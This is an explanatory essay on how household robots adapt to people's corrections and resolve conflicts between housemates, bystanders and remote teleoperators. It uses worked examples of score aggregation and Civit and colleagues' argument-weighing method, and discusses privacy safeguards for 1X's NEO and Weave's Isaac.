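Other instructions are exactly what the person meant and still turn out badly. A cook who tells the robot to carry cups lower may not realise that they will now pass at her toddler's head height. If the robot first shows her the motion in simulation, as the Cornell team's robots did, she can find out before it carries any tea. If the robot will store the preference, one preview isn't enough, because it will also apply the preference in situations she isn't thinking about. The robot could show her the same rule applied to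 a frying pan, or with a child at the counter, and ask whether she means that too. But a preview shows only what the simulator models, so if the simulator leaves out liquid, she won't see the tea slosh.

People's wishes also change, so a robot can let old feedback fade, for example by multiplying its influence by 0.95 each day. A correction then loses half its influence in about two weeks and keeps 5 per cent after two months. If the cook wanted everything handed to her left side while her right wrist healed, the robot would gradually return to normal. But it would also forget what it had learned about a guest who comes only at Christmas. It seems better for the robot to treat an old lesson as doubtful and ask again before acting against it. Knowing why a correction was given helps more than knowing its date, because if the cook said "go slowly, the baby's asleep", the robot can drop the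 rule when the baby wakes up.

Finally, a person may ask for something unsafe, fully understand what she is asking for, and never change her mind. More feedback won't solve this, so the robot needs limits that no user can lift, stored where corrections can't change them. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO, a humanoid home robot made by 1X, will at first block cooking altogether, which is a crude limit but one that owners can't override through persuasion.

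Limits like this also override the choices of adults who would knowingly accept a risk, such as someone who wants very hot tea put straight into her hand. A reasonable compromise is to let people accept some risks to themselves, within the manufacturer's limits, but not risks to anyone else.

### Two housemates who disagree

Most research on adapting robots to people assumes a single user, as Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out. Suppose Ana wants hot tea brought to her desk and her housemate Ben is sitting in between. The robot can pass close behind his chair, take a much longer route round the table, or leave the tea in the kitchen for Ana to fetch. These are invented scores out of 10:

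| Option | Ana | Ben | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind Ben's chair | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Round the table | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Leave it in the kitchen | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The best choice depends on how the robot combines the scores. If it picks the option with the highest total, it goes behind Ben's chair. If it makes the less satisfied person as satisfied as possible, it goes round the table. It also goes round the table if each housemate can veto any option they score below 3 and the robot picks the highest total from the rest. If the owner decides, the tea goes behind the chair when Ana owns the robot and stays in the kitchen when Ben does. A vote ends in a tie. If the robot alternates between their favourites, Ana's score averages 6 and Ben's averages 4.

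Adding up the scores works only if a point means the same for Ana as it does for Ben, and learned rewards don't guarantee that. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who answers consistently gets larger differences in reward than someone who wavers, so the robot would give the consistent housemate more say. The robot could rescale the scores so that each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 10. The totals would then be 10, 10.8 and 10, and the route round the table would win. But rescaling gives a housemate who hardly cares as much influence as one who is frightened of being scalded.

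Civit and colleagues have the robot weigh reasons instead. Each option and each argument starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1, and arguments can support or attack an option or one another. For each of them, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments, subtracts the strengths of the attacking ones, and calls the result E. The final strength is

τ − τ · E² / (1 + E²) if E ≤ 0

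τ + (1 − τ) · E² / (1 + E²) if E > 0

Suppose both routes start at 0.5. Ana supports the short one because her tea is getting cold (0.6), and Ben attacks it because he often pushes his chair back without looking (0.8). Then E is −0.2 and the short route falls to 0.48, so the robot goes round the table. If the robot then detects a lid on the cup, this attacks Ben's argument with a strength of 0.7. His argument drops to 0.54 and the short route rises to 0.502, so the robot takes the short route behind his chair.

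With this method, the robot can explain its decision and change it as soon as circumstances change, without retraining. But somebody has to choose the base scores, and these scores largely determine the outcome. Each extra argument also counts, so if Ben added a second objection worth only 0.3, the robot would go round the table again. This favours people who are good at giving reasons, which is a worry in a household with a small child or someone with dementia.

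Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that tests older adults for frailty. A caregiver and the person in their care may disagree about whether to repeat a test. The person may not feel safe, and the robot may have detected a risk of falling. If the options tie, the robot can ask both people for more reasons. The example shows how the method works, but it doesn't test whether people would accept the decisions, and it doesn't involve carrying objects.

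None of these formulas accounts for who is entitled to decide what. An owner can reasonably decide which cup to use, and an employer can set the rules of a canteen kitchen. How close a knife may come to someone's body is different, because that person bears the risk. A patient, an employee or a visitor should be able to insist on more distance, and an employer shouldn't be able to reduce that distance to speed up the work. A child should be able to stop the robot, but not allow it to bring the knife closer.

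### People nobody asks

Ben at least has a say in what the robot does, but a visitor sitting in his chair might not. *COMMET* (2025) covers household conflicts in which another person is using the space the robot needs or tries to give it orders in the middle of a task. GPT-4o uses five examples of the user's choices in such conflicts to predict what the user would want in a new one. The robot therefore learns how its user wants other people to be treated, which may differ from how those people want to be treated.

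A robot also has to work out whose interests are at stake. *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots in situations where people's values conflict, has a usable criterion in its rules for writing scenarios. Someone is a stakeholder only if the robot's immediate decision materially affects them, and living in the house isn't enough. When the robot carries tea behind the visitor, the visitor is therefore a stakeholder, but a housemate asleep upstairs isn't. However, the word "immediate" can exclude people whom the decision affects later, such as a child who is upstairs when the robot leaves a knife on the counter and then comes down.

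A robot can use cautious defaults for people it can't ask. It could start from the distances that satisfied most people in Gao and colleagues' experiment, though these would still be too close for some, and come closer only to people who have taught it that they don't mind.

Bystanders also need a way to object, and the simplest is to push the arm. A push from anyone should stop the robot at once. But the update rule for pushes includes only the force, not who applied it, so a robot following the rule would store a visitor's push as the cook's preference and treat the cook differently the next day.

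### Operators who see into the home

Some of the input to home robots comes from employees of the manufacturer. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works on its own by default, but its owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't know. Weave Robotics promises "teleoperation assistance when needed to guarantee we complete tasks" for its laundry robot, Isaac 1, in an FAQ quoted by Reece (2026). For the earlier Isaac 0, New Atlas reports that a person takes control for 5 to 10 seconds at a time to make sure the folds are neat.

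These operators provide in-context human input, but the preferences the robot has to satisfy aren't their own. An operator can see that a shirt is badly folded, but not whether its owner would rather have it on a hanger. Kotapati and colleagues' expert did well with a resident there to give continuous guidance. A NEO's owner may be out, since 1X advertises that people can schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home. The operator then has to guess what the owner wants, much as the designer did.

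The operator has to see a lot to make good guesses. 1X's employee sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Weave says it collects no audio from Isaac 0. Reece objects to the whole arrangement and thinks a home robot isn't ready until it can work fully autonomously and keep everything private to the home.

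SMARTmania describes several safeguards that 1X has promised. The owner has to schedule each session and then give the operator access by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is in control. The software blurs people in the picture, and the owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

Each of these has a drawback. As SMARTmania notes, blurring people doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that isn't allowed into the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring may also hide what a careful operator most needs to see, such as a visitor flinching as the arm comes near. The owner agrees to the operator's access on everybody's behalf, so a guest may learn about the operator only from the colour of the lights, if she knows what they mean.

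Owners can refuse to let 1X use their data to improve the robot, and TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement that the data isn't sold or used to build a profile of them. If they agree, an operator's habits can spread to other homes, because every expert session helps train the model that all NEO robots share. The operators work in the United States, and 1X plans to deliver to other countries in 2027 at the earliest. A family in one of those countries could get a robot that carries knives the way 1X's employees do, and would have to correct it themselves.
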